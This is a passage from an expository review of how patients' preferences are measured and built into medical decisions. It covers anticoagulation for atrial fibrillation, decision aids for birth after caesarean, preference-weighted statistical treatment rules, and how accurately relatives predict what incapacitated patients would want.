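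*Preference-based antithrombotic therapy in atrial fibrillation* (Man-Son-Hing, Gage and colleagues, 2005) reviewed eight studies with 890 patients. In six of the studies, patients' preferences also implied less warfarin than guidelines did. The guidelines may have given too little weight to the burden of treatment. A later review, *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation*, instead calls patients' preferences a "potentially modifiable" explanation for undertreatment, and recommends that doctors teach patients about the risks so that more of them follow the guidelines. That makes sense for a patient who does not realise how likely a stroke is, but a patient who understands the risk and still dislikes the drug is not making a mistake.

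Doctors do not simply apply the guidelines either. Devereaux and colleagues interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 people in Nova Scotia whose heart disease put them at high risk of developing it. They used a probability trade-off, in which people judge the treatment itself rather than each outcome in turn. The interviewer first asked whether the person would take warfarin (or, for a physician, recommend it) if it cut strokes from 12 per 100 patients to none but raised severe bleeds from 3 to 5. If the answer was yes, the interviewer asked the same question with strokes cut only to 11, then alternated between large and small benefits until the smallest acceptable one was clear. A second series of questions fixed the benefit at 8 strokes prevented and varied the number of bleeds.

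| Warfarin, per 100 patients over two years | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes it must prevent (mean) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Share who would accept it to prevent one stroke | 74% | 38% |
| Extra severe bleeds acceptable (mean) | 17.4 | 10.3 |

Patients minded strokes more and bleeding less than the physicians did. The gap on bleeding is probably wider than the difference in means, because 57% of patients accepted 22 extra bleeds, the most the interviewers offered. The most extra bleeds a physician would accept ranged from 1 to 22, so whether a patient received warfarin could depend on which doctor they saw.

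In a commentary published with the study, Tom Fahey, who had also worked on the Protheroe study, gave reasons for caution. Different people interviewed the two groups, and the patients' interviews lasted much longer. None of the patients had had a stroke or taken warfarin, and people who have bled on warfarin report a lower quality of life. Patients who had lived through a bleed might have set a lower limit.

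The two studies seem to conflict, since one suggests that many patients would decline warfarin and the other that most would take it for a small benefit. The burden of treatment may explain part of the difference. Devereaux and colleagues cite a decision analysis in which the result depended on how patients felt about having their blood monitored. Virtually everyone who did not mind the inconvenience was better off with warfarin. The result of the worked example also depends on this burden, and changes when the value assigned to life on warfarin falls below 0.944.

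### How newer drugs have changed the choice

That burden has since eased. Osasu, Cooper and Mitchell (2021), in *Patients’ and clinicians’ perceptions of oral anticoagulants in atrial fibrillation*, describe a shift from warfarin to direct oral anticoagulants, newer blood thinners promoted as safer. These drugs do not require the regular blood tests that doctors use to adjust warfarin doses. A patient who hates the tests might rate life on warfarin at 0.93 and life on a newer drug at 0.97. With the risks and other utilities in the first table, warfarin would score 0.904, the newer drug 0.940, and no treatment 0.917. By these scores, she should refuse warfarin but accept the newer drug, although her view of strokes has not changed.

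The 61% figure from 2000 is therefore weak evidence of how many patients would want a blood thinner today. If fewer people find treatment a burden, patients' values matter less in deciding whether to take a blood thinner and more in choosing which one. *Informed Decision Making for Anticoagulation Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation* (2023) describes the decision as a choice between warfarin and a newer drug, with important trade-offs.

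Patients seem to agree more about the outcomes than about the routine of treatment. Wang, Lu and colleagues ran a discrete choice experiment, *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, and found that patients in China, Taiwan and South Korea would accept more non-disabling events in return for a lower risk of death or disability, but varied in how they preferred to take the drug. In *Patient Preferences for Nonvitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulants in Stroke Prevention*, Wilke, Meinecke and colleagues (2019) asked 758 European patients already on the newer drugs about daily doses, tablet size, whether they had to take the drug with food, and distance to their doctor. Patients preferred one dose a day. Some of the researchers worked for Bayer, which sells a once-daily blood thinner. The choices did not include strokes or bleeding, so the study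 cannot show how much extra risk patients would accept for a once-daily dose.

### A trial that dropped the standard gamble

Decision analysis depends on patients understanding the questions, and one trial found that many did not. DARTS II, run from Newcastle, England, enrolled people over 60 with atrial fibrillation. According to its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Decision Analysis in Routine Treatment II* (2002), the trial began with three groups. One used a full computer tool that included a standard gamble, another used a shortened tool, and the third received advice from paper guidelines.

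Researchers watched consultations and interviewed 30 participants during the trial. *Qualitative methods in a randomised controlled trial* reports that they found the gamble was confusing people and was unlikely to produce valid data on their values. The team stopped that arm in October 2003 and continued with the other two. Earlier pilot work had shown that older patients could complete the exercise, but evidently not that they understood it.

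A computer would not have detected the problem, because a patient who misunderstands the standard gamble still gives a number. The program combines that number with the probabilities and produces a recommendation that looks as personal as any other. The team noticed the misunderstanding because researchers were in the room. The failure does not discredit other ways of asking patients about their values, but it is a reason not to use software that gives older patients a standard gamble with no one there to check that they understand it.

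The utilities in the worked example also came from standard gambles with similar patients. Only 69 of the 180 people approached agreed to take part, and 57 completed the interview. *How patients with atrial fibrillation value different health outcomes* recommends caution in applying the figures to individual patients, and suggests using them as a starting point for exploring each patient's preferences.

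### Birth after a caesarean: the DiAMOND trial

The largest test of computed recommendations in this group concerned birth after caesarean and used a simpler way of asking women about their values. A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another, with the risks of surgery, or attempt a vaginal birth. An attempt carries a small risk that the scar on her womb will tear, and it may end in an emergency caesarean.

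Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007), in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean*, randomly assigned 742 women in south-west England and Scotland to one of three groups. All received the usual care from midwives and obstetricians, and two groups also used a program on a laptop that a researcher brought to them:

- The information program described the outcomes for mother and baby of a planned vaginal birth, a planned caesarean and an emergency caesarean, and gave the probability of each.
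- The decision analysis program described the same outcomes without their probabilities. Each woman rated every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program combined her ratings with the probabilities in a decision tree she could not see. She received a printout naming her "preferred option".

The two main measures were how the woman gave birth and her decisional conflict, a 100-point score from a questionnaire on how unsure a person feels about a choice and why.

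| | Usual care | Information | Decision analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisional conflict compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | – | 6.2 points lower (3.7 to 8.7) | 4.0 points lower (1.5 to 6.5) |
| Vaginal births | 30% | 29% | 37% |

The 29% comes from HEXI's *Making decisions about birth after caesarean*, a University of Oxford website about the experiences of women in the trial. The site also reports that women who used either program knew more about the risks and felt less anxious than women who had usual care alone.

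Both programs therefore helped, but the recommendation did not reduce uncertainty more than information did. The protocol defined an important difference as 5.25 to 7.5 points. The effect of the information program reached that range, while the effect of decision analysis fell short. The two confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the trial does not show that information was better.

The result for vaginal birth is less certain. After adjustment, the odds of a vaginal birth were 1.42 times as high with decision analysis as with usual care, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 2.14, so the true effect could be anything from a slight fall in the odds to a doubling. Montgomery and colleagues had planned the trial to detect odds ratios of 2.1 to 2.4, so it was too small to reliably detect an effect if the true odds ratio was about 1.4. They conclude that decision analysis "might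 substantially affect" national caesarean rates, which is possible but not yet shown.

A higher rate of vaginal birth would not show that the program worked as intended either, because the researchers were not trying to promote vaginal birth. An increase is welcome only if the additional women wanted one. How a woman gives birth also depends on events in labour. Of 27 women whose interviews appear on the HEXI site, six had a different birth from the one they had hoped for, including four who wanted a vaginal birth and had an emergency caesarean. Decisional conflict is a weak measure for another reason, which is that a woman can feel sure of a choice that does not suit her. Value congruence, which Debrabander and Mertes recommend measuring for programs like Watson, would have come closer to testing whether the recommendations suited the women who received them.

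The hidden decision tree makes the results harder to interpret. Women in the decision analysis group received a recommendation but not the probabilities, while women in the information group received the probabilities but no recommendation. Seeing the probabilities may be what reassured people. If so, a program that offered both might have done better than either, but no group in the trial received both.

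Hiding the tree from patients also hides how close the options' scores are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt at vaginal birth succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise ends in an emergency caesarean. A woman rates vaginal birth at 0.95, planned caesarean at 0.85 and emergency caesarean at 0.60. An attempt then scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845, so planned caesarean is recommended by a margin of 0.005. If she had rated emergency caesarean at 0.62, the attempt would have scored 0.851 and been recommended instead. If the printout names only the recommended option, she can't tell that a slightly different rating would have changed it. Showing her both scores would have avoided the opacity that Di Nucci feared.

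### Whether there are preferences to measure

A deeper objection, which applies to every method of elicitation, is that people may not have a settled preference about an unfamiliar outcome until someone asks, and may then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the interview partly creates the utility, and the program treats it as more precise than it is. Women in the caesarean trial often had no firm idea beforehand of how they wanted to give birth, and many looked to doctors and midwives for guidance.

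The best-known evidence concerns framing. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil and Pauker, who had both worked on the 1981 study of speech and survival, joined two other researchers to ask people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage:

- Surgery: 90 after treatment, 68 after one year, 34 after five years
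- Radiation: 100 after treatment, 77 after one year, 22 after five years

Others read the same facts stated as deaths, with 10 patients dying during treatment if they had surgery and none if they had radiation. Of those who saw survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw deaths. A program that inferred values from these answers would score the second group as caring much more about surviving the next few weeks, although the two groups differed only in what they had read.

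The method used to elicit patients' values can also change the recommendation. Devereaux and colleagues cite a comparison in which decision analysis and the probability trade-off led to significantly different recommendations for patients with atrial fibrillation. Patients' earlier decisions may also affect their answers. In another study they cite, patients who were not taking warfarin required a larger reduction in strokes than those who were. Patients who declined it after the interview did not see themselves as at risk, although they had been shown in the interview that they were. Devereaux and colleagues suspect that people adjust their beliefs to fit decisions they have already made. An earlier dislike of the drug could also explain why those patients were not taking it, but not why they denied the risk.

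One reply is that some apparent inconsistency comes from leaving things out of the calculation. In the Nova Scotia interviews, when warfarin caused 2 extra bleeds, the average patient wanted it to prevent at least 1.8 strokes, which makes a stroke about as bad as 1.1 bleeds. When it prevented 8 strokes, the average patient accepted up to 17.4 extra bleeds, which makes a stroke as bad as 2.2. But the interviewers had also described the inconvenience and cost of treatment. If patients considered these as bad as 2.5 bleeds per 100 people treated, and each stroke as bad as 2.5 bleeds, both answers follow almost exactly. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that omitting an outcome patients considered can make consistent answers look contradictory.

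Preferences may also be steadier over time than the objection suggests. Devereaux and colleagues did not interview anyone twice, but they cite several studies in which people's thresholds for taking blood thinners remained stable. This is evidence against people inventing their answers afresh each time, but their answers could still have a lasting bias, since someone who hears the same one-sided question twice may give the same one-sided answer. Thresholds that are stable between interviews may also change after a stroke or a bleed, as the difference between healthy people and patients treated for laryngeal cancer suggests.

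Defenders of elicitation can also point to problems with the alternatives. Framing influenced the doctors in the lung cancer experiment as well as the patients, and the physicians in Nova Scotia disagreed widely about bleeding. A fixed objective is consistent, but an imperfect measurement of what a patient wants may still be closer to that patient's values than an accurate measurement of someone else's. That depends on whether patients differ from one another more than one patient's answers change with how the question is asked, which none of these trials measured.

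Designers can reduce the distortion by changing how they ask. The DiAMOND information program showed every woman both the chance that each outcome would happen and the chance that it would not, in numbers and in pictures. Patients can also judge the results. In the comparison that Devereaux and colleagues cite, patients saw the treatment thresholds each method had produced for them, and more than twice as many said they would rely on the probability trade-off as on decision analysis.

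Clinicians can also use the arithmetic to find which answers need the most care. In the first warfarin example, raising the utility of a severe stroke from 0 to 0.4 still leaves warfarin ahead, by 0.963 to 0.941, so a vague answer there matters little. But lowering the utility of life on warfarin from 0.95 to 0.94 reverses the recommendation. A clinician could spend the available time on the question about life on warfarin, ask it in two different ways, and, if the two answers lead to different treatments, tell the patient that the choice is close.

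## Learned treatment rules that weigh outcomes by each patient's preferences

The decision analyses for blood thinners and caesareans combined patients' stated values with probabilities from published evidence. Statisticians have also developed treatment rules that learn from records of how well different patients did on each treatment. Most of these rules recommend the treatment likely to do best on one outcome that the designers chose, as the AI Clinician did with survival. A smaller group takes patients' preferences into account. For example, *Estimating optimal individualized treatment rules with multistate processes* (Bakoyannis, 2023) uses trial records of how patients move between states of illness, so that a rule can weigh length of life against its quality.

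### A rule for two treatments

*Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* (Butler, Laber and colleagues, 2018) works out a simple case with one decision, two treatments and two outcomes. The outcomes might be symptom relief and freedom from side effects, both scored so that higher is better. The rule uses earlier patients' records to predict both scores for a new patient under each treatment. It then needs a measure of how much she cares about one outcome compared with the other.

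It would be convenient if patients could name that weight themselves, but Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021), in *Precision Medicine*, consider this unrealistic without special training. Butler and colleagues use a yes-or-no questionnaire instead. They assume that each patient has a hidden preference, *H*, which can be any positive or negative number, and that a higher *H* means she cares more about relief of symptoms. The chance that she answers yes to a question is

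1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bH*))

where *a* reflects how readily people say yes to that question and *b* how strongly the answer depends on *H*. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 3, a patient whose *H* is 1 says yes 95% of the time and one whose *H* is −1 says yes 5% of the time, so the answer reveals a lot. If *b* is only 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the answer reveals little. The program estimates *a* and *b* for each question from everyone's answers, then finds the *H* that best fits each patient's own answers.

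The last step turns *H* into a weight between 0 and 1, written Φ(*H*), which is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *H*. The utility of a treatment is Φ(*H*) times its efficacy score plus (1 − Φ(*H*)) times its score for freedom from side effects.

Take a treatment 1 that scores 8 for efficacy and 3 for freedom from side effects, and a treatment 2 that scores 5 and 7. If *w* is the weight on efficacy, their utilities are:

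- Treatment 1: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Treatment 2: 5*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 2*w*

Treatment 1 wins when *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Hidden preference (*H*) | Weight on efficacy | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 3.79 | 6.68 | Treatment 2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 6.00 | Treatment 2 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 7.21 | 5.32 | Treatment 1 |

These weights depend on the units of the scores. If researchers scored efficacy out of 100 instead of 10, the treatments would score 80 and 50, and the tipping point would fall from 4/7 to about 0.12. The patient in the middle row would then get treatment 1, although neither the drugs nor her views had changed. Butler and colleagues apply a suitable transformation to the outcomes before combining them, but whoever chooses it also decides how much relief offsets a given amount of side effects.

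The questionnaire has a similar weakness. Its answers can show that one patient cares more about symptoms than another does, but not how many side effects either would accept. The model would fit the same answers equally well if everyone's *H* were higher by 1 and each question's *a* changed to match, so the designer has to assume how *H* varies across patients. If the designer assumes a standard bell curve, about half of patients will get a weight above 0.5, even in a population where nearly everyone would accept severe side effects for some relief. Butler and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct and there are enough patients and questions, their rule does as well as one based on each patient's true preference. Adding a question about an actual trade-off would help set the scale.

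They applied the rule to data from CATIE, a trial that randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to one of four newer antipsychotics or to perphenazine, an older one. They grouped the newer drugs together to get two treatments. The analysis used nine of the ten yes-or-no questions in the Drug Attitude Inventory, which patients answered at the start of the trial. According to Kosorok and colleagues, a rule based on symptoms alone tended to favour the newer drugs, one based on side effects alone tended to favour perphenazine, and the preference-weighted rule fell in between.

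The researchers analyzed existing trial data, so nobody took a drug because of the rule, and the analysis cannot show whether patients would have been happier with the recommended drug. The inventory may also be a poor guide to the trade-offs patients would make. A patient who distrusts all antipsychotics might still want the more effective one if she had to take something.

### Several stages and changing preferences

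Long illnesses require a series of decisions, and a patient's priorities may change between them. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, imagine a student with epilepsy who is willing to give up driving to keep a clear head at college, but reverses that choice after moving to the suburbs. If his two drugs had the same scores as treatments 1 and 2, and his weight on controlling seizures rose from 0.3 at college to 0.8 after the move, the better choice would change from drug 2 (6.4 versus 4.5) to drug 1 (7.0 versus 5.4).

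Their method, APP-RL, handles several stages, more than two treatments at each stage, and questions with more than two possible answers. It learns a rule from past patients as follows:

1. Patients fill in a questionnaire at each stage, and the program estimates each patient's *H* for that stage. It starts with a guess, uses it to estimate how each question relates to *H*, revises the guess, and repeats until the figures settle.
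2. It calculates each patient's utility at that stage, Φ(*H*)*F* + (1 − Φ(*H*))*S*, where *F* is the score for efficacy and *S* the score for freedom from side effects.
3. It estimates the utility that patients would have had on treatments they did not receive. For this it combines a model of patients' utility with a model of who receives which treatment, and the estimate is sound if either model is right.
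4. It grows a decision tree. It divides patients into two groups by a characteristic such as age, choosing the division and the pair of treatments that give the highest average utility. It then divides each group again, and stops when the groups become too small or the gain becomes negligible. Everyone in a final group gets the same recommendation.
5. It builds the tree for the last stage first and works back to the first stage, a procedure called backward induction.

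The program works backwards because a treatment that suits the patient now may worsen the later options. Suppose starting the student on drug 2 scores 6.4 but leaves him with at most 4.0 at the next stage, while starting on drug 1 scores 4.5 and leaves him with up to 7.0. Drug 1 has the higher total, 11.5 to 10.4, although it is worse for the first stage alone. The program can make this comparison only after finding the best second-stage treatment. Many past patients did not receive that treatment, so the program raises their scores by an estimate of what they lost.

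At the first stage, a new patient has not yet filled in the second questionnaire, so the program has to rely on how satisfied similar patients were later. This means it is partly predicting what she will come to want.

For all this to work, Zhong and Wang make four assumptions:

- A patient's recorded outcome is the outcome that her treatment would produce in her.
- Among patients with the same history and questionnaire answers, who received which treatment had nothing to do with how well they would have done on it.
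- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment.
- For patients with the same history and answers, the hidden preference reveals nothing more about which treatment they received or how well they would do on any treatment.

The first three are standard in research that estimates the effects of treatments. The fourth applies only to methods with a hidden preference, and ordinary care can easily violate it. A patient who dreads drowsiness may ask her doctor for a milder drug, or skip doses of a strong one. If the questionnaire does not pick up her dread, the program may estimate that the strong drug works poorly in people like her. Randomly assigning the drugs would stop her request from affecting which drug she gets, but she could still skip doses.

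### What the simulations tested

Zhong and Wang tested their method only on simulated patients. They ran each test 200 times and measured how often the method found the best treatment or, in two-stage tests, the best treatment at both stages.

| Simulated problem | Patients in the data | APP-RL | Method of Butler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, two treatments | 300 | 87.1% | 70.6% |
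| One stage, two treatments | 1,000 | 96.6% | 77.3% |
| One stage, three treatments | 1,000 | 97.5% | Not applicable |
| Two stages, three treatments each, best rule is a tree | 1,000 | 91.6% | Not applicable |
| Two stages, three treatments each, best rule is not a tree | 1,000 | 81.6% | Not applicable |

Random choice would get both stages right about one time in nine, so these are good results. But the comparison with the older method favours APP-RL, because in the two-treatment problem the best treatment depended on whether two patient characteristics fell above or below certain cut-offs. A decision tree can match that pattern exactly, unlike the linear models the older method used.

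The one-stage tests also leave out the case that matters most for patients' values, in which a patient's preferences change which treatment is best for her. Zhong and Wang set the scores so that the right treatment added the same amount to every patient's utility, whatever her preference. Two simulated patients with the same characteristics therefore always had the same best treatment, even if one cared only about efficacy and the other only about side effects. In the two-stage tests, preferences could affect the choice of second treatment, but only through how well the first had suited the patient.

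The trees have the same limitation. Zhong and Wang describe them as dividing patients by their characteristics and not by their questionnaire answers, although the general method would allow both. For example, two clinically identical patients might put weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on efficacy. If treatment 1 gives them an average utility of 5.75 and treatment 2 gives them 5.90, the tree recommends treatment 2 to both, even though the first patient would prefer treatment 1, by 7.0 to 5.4. A tree that also divided patients by their answers would give each the treatment she prefers and raise the average to 6.70. Without those answers, the rule reflects the average preferences of similar patients. The rule of Butler and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the new patient's own answers in the final comparison.

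Zhong and Wang write that they know of no other method that handles preferences with several stages and several treatments, but there is closely related work. Butler (2016), in *Using Patient Preferences to Estimate Optimal Treatment Strategies for Competing Outcomes*, had already extended the questionnaire approach to several stages with preferences that evolve. Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, allow any number of outcomes and stages. They tested their method in simulations modelled on trials such as BEST, which studies treatments for chronic low back pain.

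The two newer methods treat a change in a patient's answers differently. Zitovsky and colleagues assume one underlying preference and use each set of answers to refine their estimate of it. Zhong and Wang let the preference change and rely on the latest questionnaire. This second approach suits the student who moves house, but it would give full weight to a form he filled in carelessly on a bad day. Both approaches assume that the answers reflect an existing preference, which is doubtful if patients construct their preferences in response to the questions.

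### An antidepressant tool tested on patients

Researchers have tested one tool of this general kind on patients, though it gives their preferences a limited role. The tool, PETRUSHKA, helps patients and doctors choose an antidepressant. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, 2025) built it using data from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants and the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. For each drug, it predicts how severe the patient's depression will be after eight weeks, how likely she is to stop taking the drug, and how likely she is to get each of 30 side effects. The patient says which side effects she most wants to avoid. The tool then shows the three highest-ranked drugs without their names, and reveals a drug's name only after she and the doctor have selected it.

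Efficacy, the chance of stopping and side effects each count for a third of the score. Patients can divide up the third for side effects but cannot change its size. Suppose that a woman cares mostly about avoiding sexual side effects, and that two drugs have these scores, with higher always better:

| | Efficacy | Staying on the drug | Avoiding sexual side effects | Score with equal thirds | Score with her own weights (20%, 20%, 60%) |
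|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug P | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Drug Q | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Even if she puts all of the third of the weight she controls on sexual side effects, the tool ranks drug P first, although drug Q suits her better by her own weights. The objective therefore fixes the weights of the three categories and lets her adjust the weights only within one of them. The tool also omits some outcomes. Ostinelli and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out emotional blunting, which matters to many patients.

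The trial of the tool enrolled 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK. After eight weeks, 17% of those who used the tool had stopped taking their prescribed antidepressant, compared with 27% of those who received usual care. University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports that depression and anxiety had also improved more in the group that used the tool by 24 weeks. The 24-week result is less certain, because fewer than half of the patients in each group provided a depression score at that point and the trial was not double-blind.

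This is encouraging evidence for the tool as a whole. But the trial compared the tool with usual care, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using patients' preferences rather than from better predictions or a structured conversation about side effects. A third group using the same predictions without the preferences would have helped separate these effects.

### Choosing which questions to ask

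The more outcomes a rule includes, the more trade-offs somebody has to judge. Neither patients nor doctors can answer hundreds of questions, and most of the answers would not affect the decision. The choice between treatments 1 and 2 depends only on whether *w* is above or below 4/7, so weights of 0.8 and 0.9 lead to the same recommendation. The most useful question is therefore whether the patient would give up 4 points of freedom from side effects for 3 points of efficacy.

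In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) describe a program that shows a clinician two descriptions of how a patient might be doing and has the clinician choose the better one. After each answer, it picks the comparison likely to reveal most about the probability that the first treatment's result would be preferable to the second's. If that probability is above one half, it recommends the first treatment. Older methods instead pick the comparisons that reveal most about the clinician's preferences in general, including preferences that don't affect the choice of treatment.

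They tested the procedure on Parkinson's disease, which doctors commonly treat with levodopa or with drugs called dopamine agonists. They used real patients' records to generate 2,000 artificial patients with 13 outcomes each, including tremor, sleep, mood and hallucinations. In one test, the agonist improved tremor but worsened thinking, more so in older patients and over longer periods. After 80 comparisons, the new procedure's estimates were more accurate than the two older methods' estimates after 100 and 120. Its regret, a measure of wrong recommendations that counts clear-cut cases more heavily, was about a third of the better older method's.

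The researchers had added that difference between the drugs. In the artificial patients as first generated, the two treatments had nearly identical results, and the new procedure did no better than the older ones. This makes sense, because careful questioning about trade-offs helps little when the treatments hardly differ.

The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated clinician whose values they chose themselves, not on patients or real clinicians. The weights varied with the patient's age and sex, so two women of the same age would have the same weights, however differently they felt about tremor. Giordani and colleagues state that the recommendations have no clinical meaning, and that clinical use would require the preferences of real clinicians and ideally of patients. In principle, patients could answer the procedure's questions themselves. Asking few questions would then be valuable,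 because someone who is ill may manage ten comparisons but not 80.

In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021) infer the weights from clinicians' past treatment decisions instead of asking patients questions. The method assumes that clinicians try to do what is best for each patient but don't always succeed. If clinicians share a bias, the weights will reflect that bias as if it were their patients' values. In Rapid City, for example, the main breast cancer surgeon did not offer lumpectomy, and almost no women had one. Weights inferred from records there might suggest that the women cared little about keeping a breast.

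Asking patients directly carries a different risk, because they may work out which answers lead to the treatment they want. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) shows that treatment rules can significantly reduce welfare if they ignore such strategic answers. Patients have little reason to exaggerate when the rule serves only their own preferences, but they have more reason when a health service uses their answers to ration an expensive drug.

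### What a weighted sum cannot do

Most of these methods add up the outcomes after multiplying each by a weight. Some reasonable preferences do not fit that form. Suppose that three treatments have these scores for efficacy and freedom from side effects:

| Treatment | Efficacy | Freedom from side effects | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

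Whatever *w* is, either A or B scores at least 5, so C never has the highest score. Yet a patient may well want C, because A leaves her with the worst possible side effects and B does nothing for her illness, while C gives her some relief with side effects she can tolerate. A weighted sum treats each point as equally valuable, so it counts the tenth point of efficacy as making up for the loss of the first point of freedom from side effects, even though it does not for this patient.

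Asking her more about *w* would not help, because the formula cannot represent what she wants. If C scored 6 on both outcomes, it would rank first for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. With scores of 4, it never ranks first, even though it is the most balanced option.

Butler and colleagues have a partial defence. They prove that with two treatments, some weighted sum gives the right choice for any patient who never prefers a treatment that is worse on both outcomes. But selecting C over A requires a weight below 0.4, and selecting C over B requires one above 0.6, so no single weight works for the patient who wants C when all three treatments are available. The guarantee therefore fails once there is a third treatment, which is the situation APP-RL was meant to handle.

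A designer could use a different formula, such as one that ranks treatments by the lower of their two scores. That would put C first for every patient, including those who would gladly accept severe side effects for a cure. The designer would then need to learn which formula fits each patient, as well as the weights. Alice, who wanted to live until her grandchild's birth, would need another formula, with a jump in value at a particular date.

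### Leaving the choice open

Another approach removes only the treatments that no sensible patient would choose. It keeps the Pareto set, meaning every treatment that no other treatment beats. One treatment beats another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Treatments A, B and C are all in the set. A treatment D that scored 3 on both outcomes would be left out, because C is better on both. This approach requires no weights, and a patient who wants C can find it in the set. Zhong and Wang suggest producing such a set as a future extension of their method.

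The Pareto set works best with few outcomes. If two treatments differ at random on two unrelated outcomes, the chance that the first is better on both is one in four. With the 13 outcomes in the Parkinson's study, the chance is one in 8,192, so the set would usually contain every treatment and wouldn't narrow the patient's choice. A treatment that is worse in every important respect also stays in the set if the program mistakenly predicts a trivial advantage on one outcome.

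Laber and Lizotte (2013), in *Set-Valued Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Competing Outcomes*, developed a method that recommends a set of treatments at each decision point rather than a single treatment. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012) explains the advantage over combining the outcomes into a single score. A combined score works well for patients whose preferences it closely matches but can work poorly for others, and researchers cannot know a future patient's preferences when they collect the data.

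One way to build such a rule is to ignore differences too small to matter, for example those under 2 points. If treatment 1 scored 8 and 3 and treatment 2 scored 5 and 7, the rule would return both, because each is clearly better on one outcome. If treatment 1 instead scored 8 and 6, the rule would return only treatment 1, because it would be only 1 point worse on side effects. The Pareto set would still include both. The shorter list is easier to use, but it relies on the designer's decision that 1 point of side effects is negligible, and a violinist might not consider slightly numb fingers negligible. Patients should be able to see and change the margin, because its size is a value judgement.

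Set-valued rules are harder to build when treatment has several stages, because the value of a treatment today depends on what the patient will choose later, and the rule deliberately leaves that choice open.

The method in *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) also returns several treatments, but it selects those whose expected benefit is close to the best. If the benefit is survival and three treatments have survival rates of 62%, 61% and 40%, the list might contain only the first two, and the patient could then choose between them by their side effects. This is useful when the leading treatments are nearly equal on the main outcome. It would not have helped the patients with laryngeal cancer in the 1981 example. Those who cared most about keeping their voices wanted radiation, which would probably not have made the list because its survival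 rate was 40%, against 60% for surgery.

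## Patients who cannot speak for themselves: predicting what they would want

Treatment rules that use a patient's own preferences only work if the patient can answer questions. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman who cannot communicate. Six months after her heart stopped, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to go on living.

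*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) describes two standards for making treatment decisions on a patient's behalf. Under substituted judgment, decision-makers choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best interests standard, they choose what is best for her overall well-being, which also depends partly on her values. An advance directive, in which people record the treatment they would want, can help with both. But most people never write one, and those who do often fail to foresee the situation they end up in. Someone else, usually a relative, then has to predict what the patient would want.

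### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and a relative or chosen representative guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when patients had chosen the person guessing or had discussed their wishes with that person beforehand.

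*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors in a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 or over whose partners had answered the same questions. When asked whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the heart or breathing stopped, 27.3% gave the wrong answer, and others said they had no idea. Yet more than 80% believed they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well. Out of three questions, these people got only about half a question more right than those who said they didn't know their partner's wishes.

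Relatives mispredict a patient's wishes partly because they assume that the patient thinks as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, found that 153 people in relationships expected their partners to make decisions similar to their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people meant to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, tested whether relatives might still understand a person's broader outlook while missing particular choices. They had 90 pairs of relatives rank 47 statements about the end of life, and found those predictions inadequate too.

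These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much people's preferences differ. In the Swiss survey, 94.6% would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they had lost the capacity to decide and were unlikely to regain it. Partners identified this preference correctly 81.3% of the time, so assuming that everyone would refuse would have been more accurate than asking partners. Preferences vary so little here that a fixed rule suits this decision. Preferences about CPR varied more. In the survey, 63.3% wanted it, so a rule of always giving it would go against the wishes of many of the others.

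### Predicting from similar people

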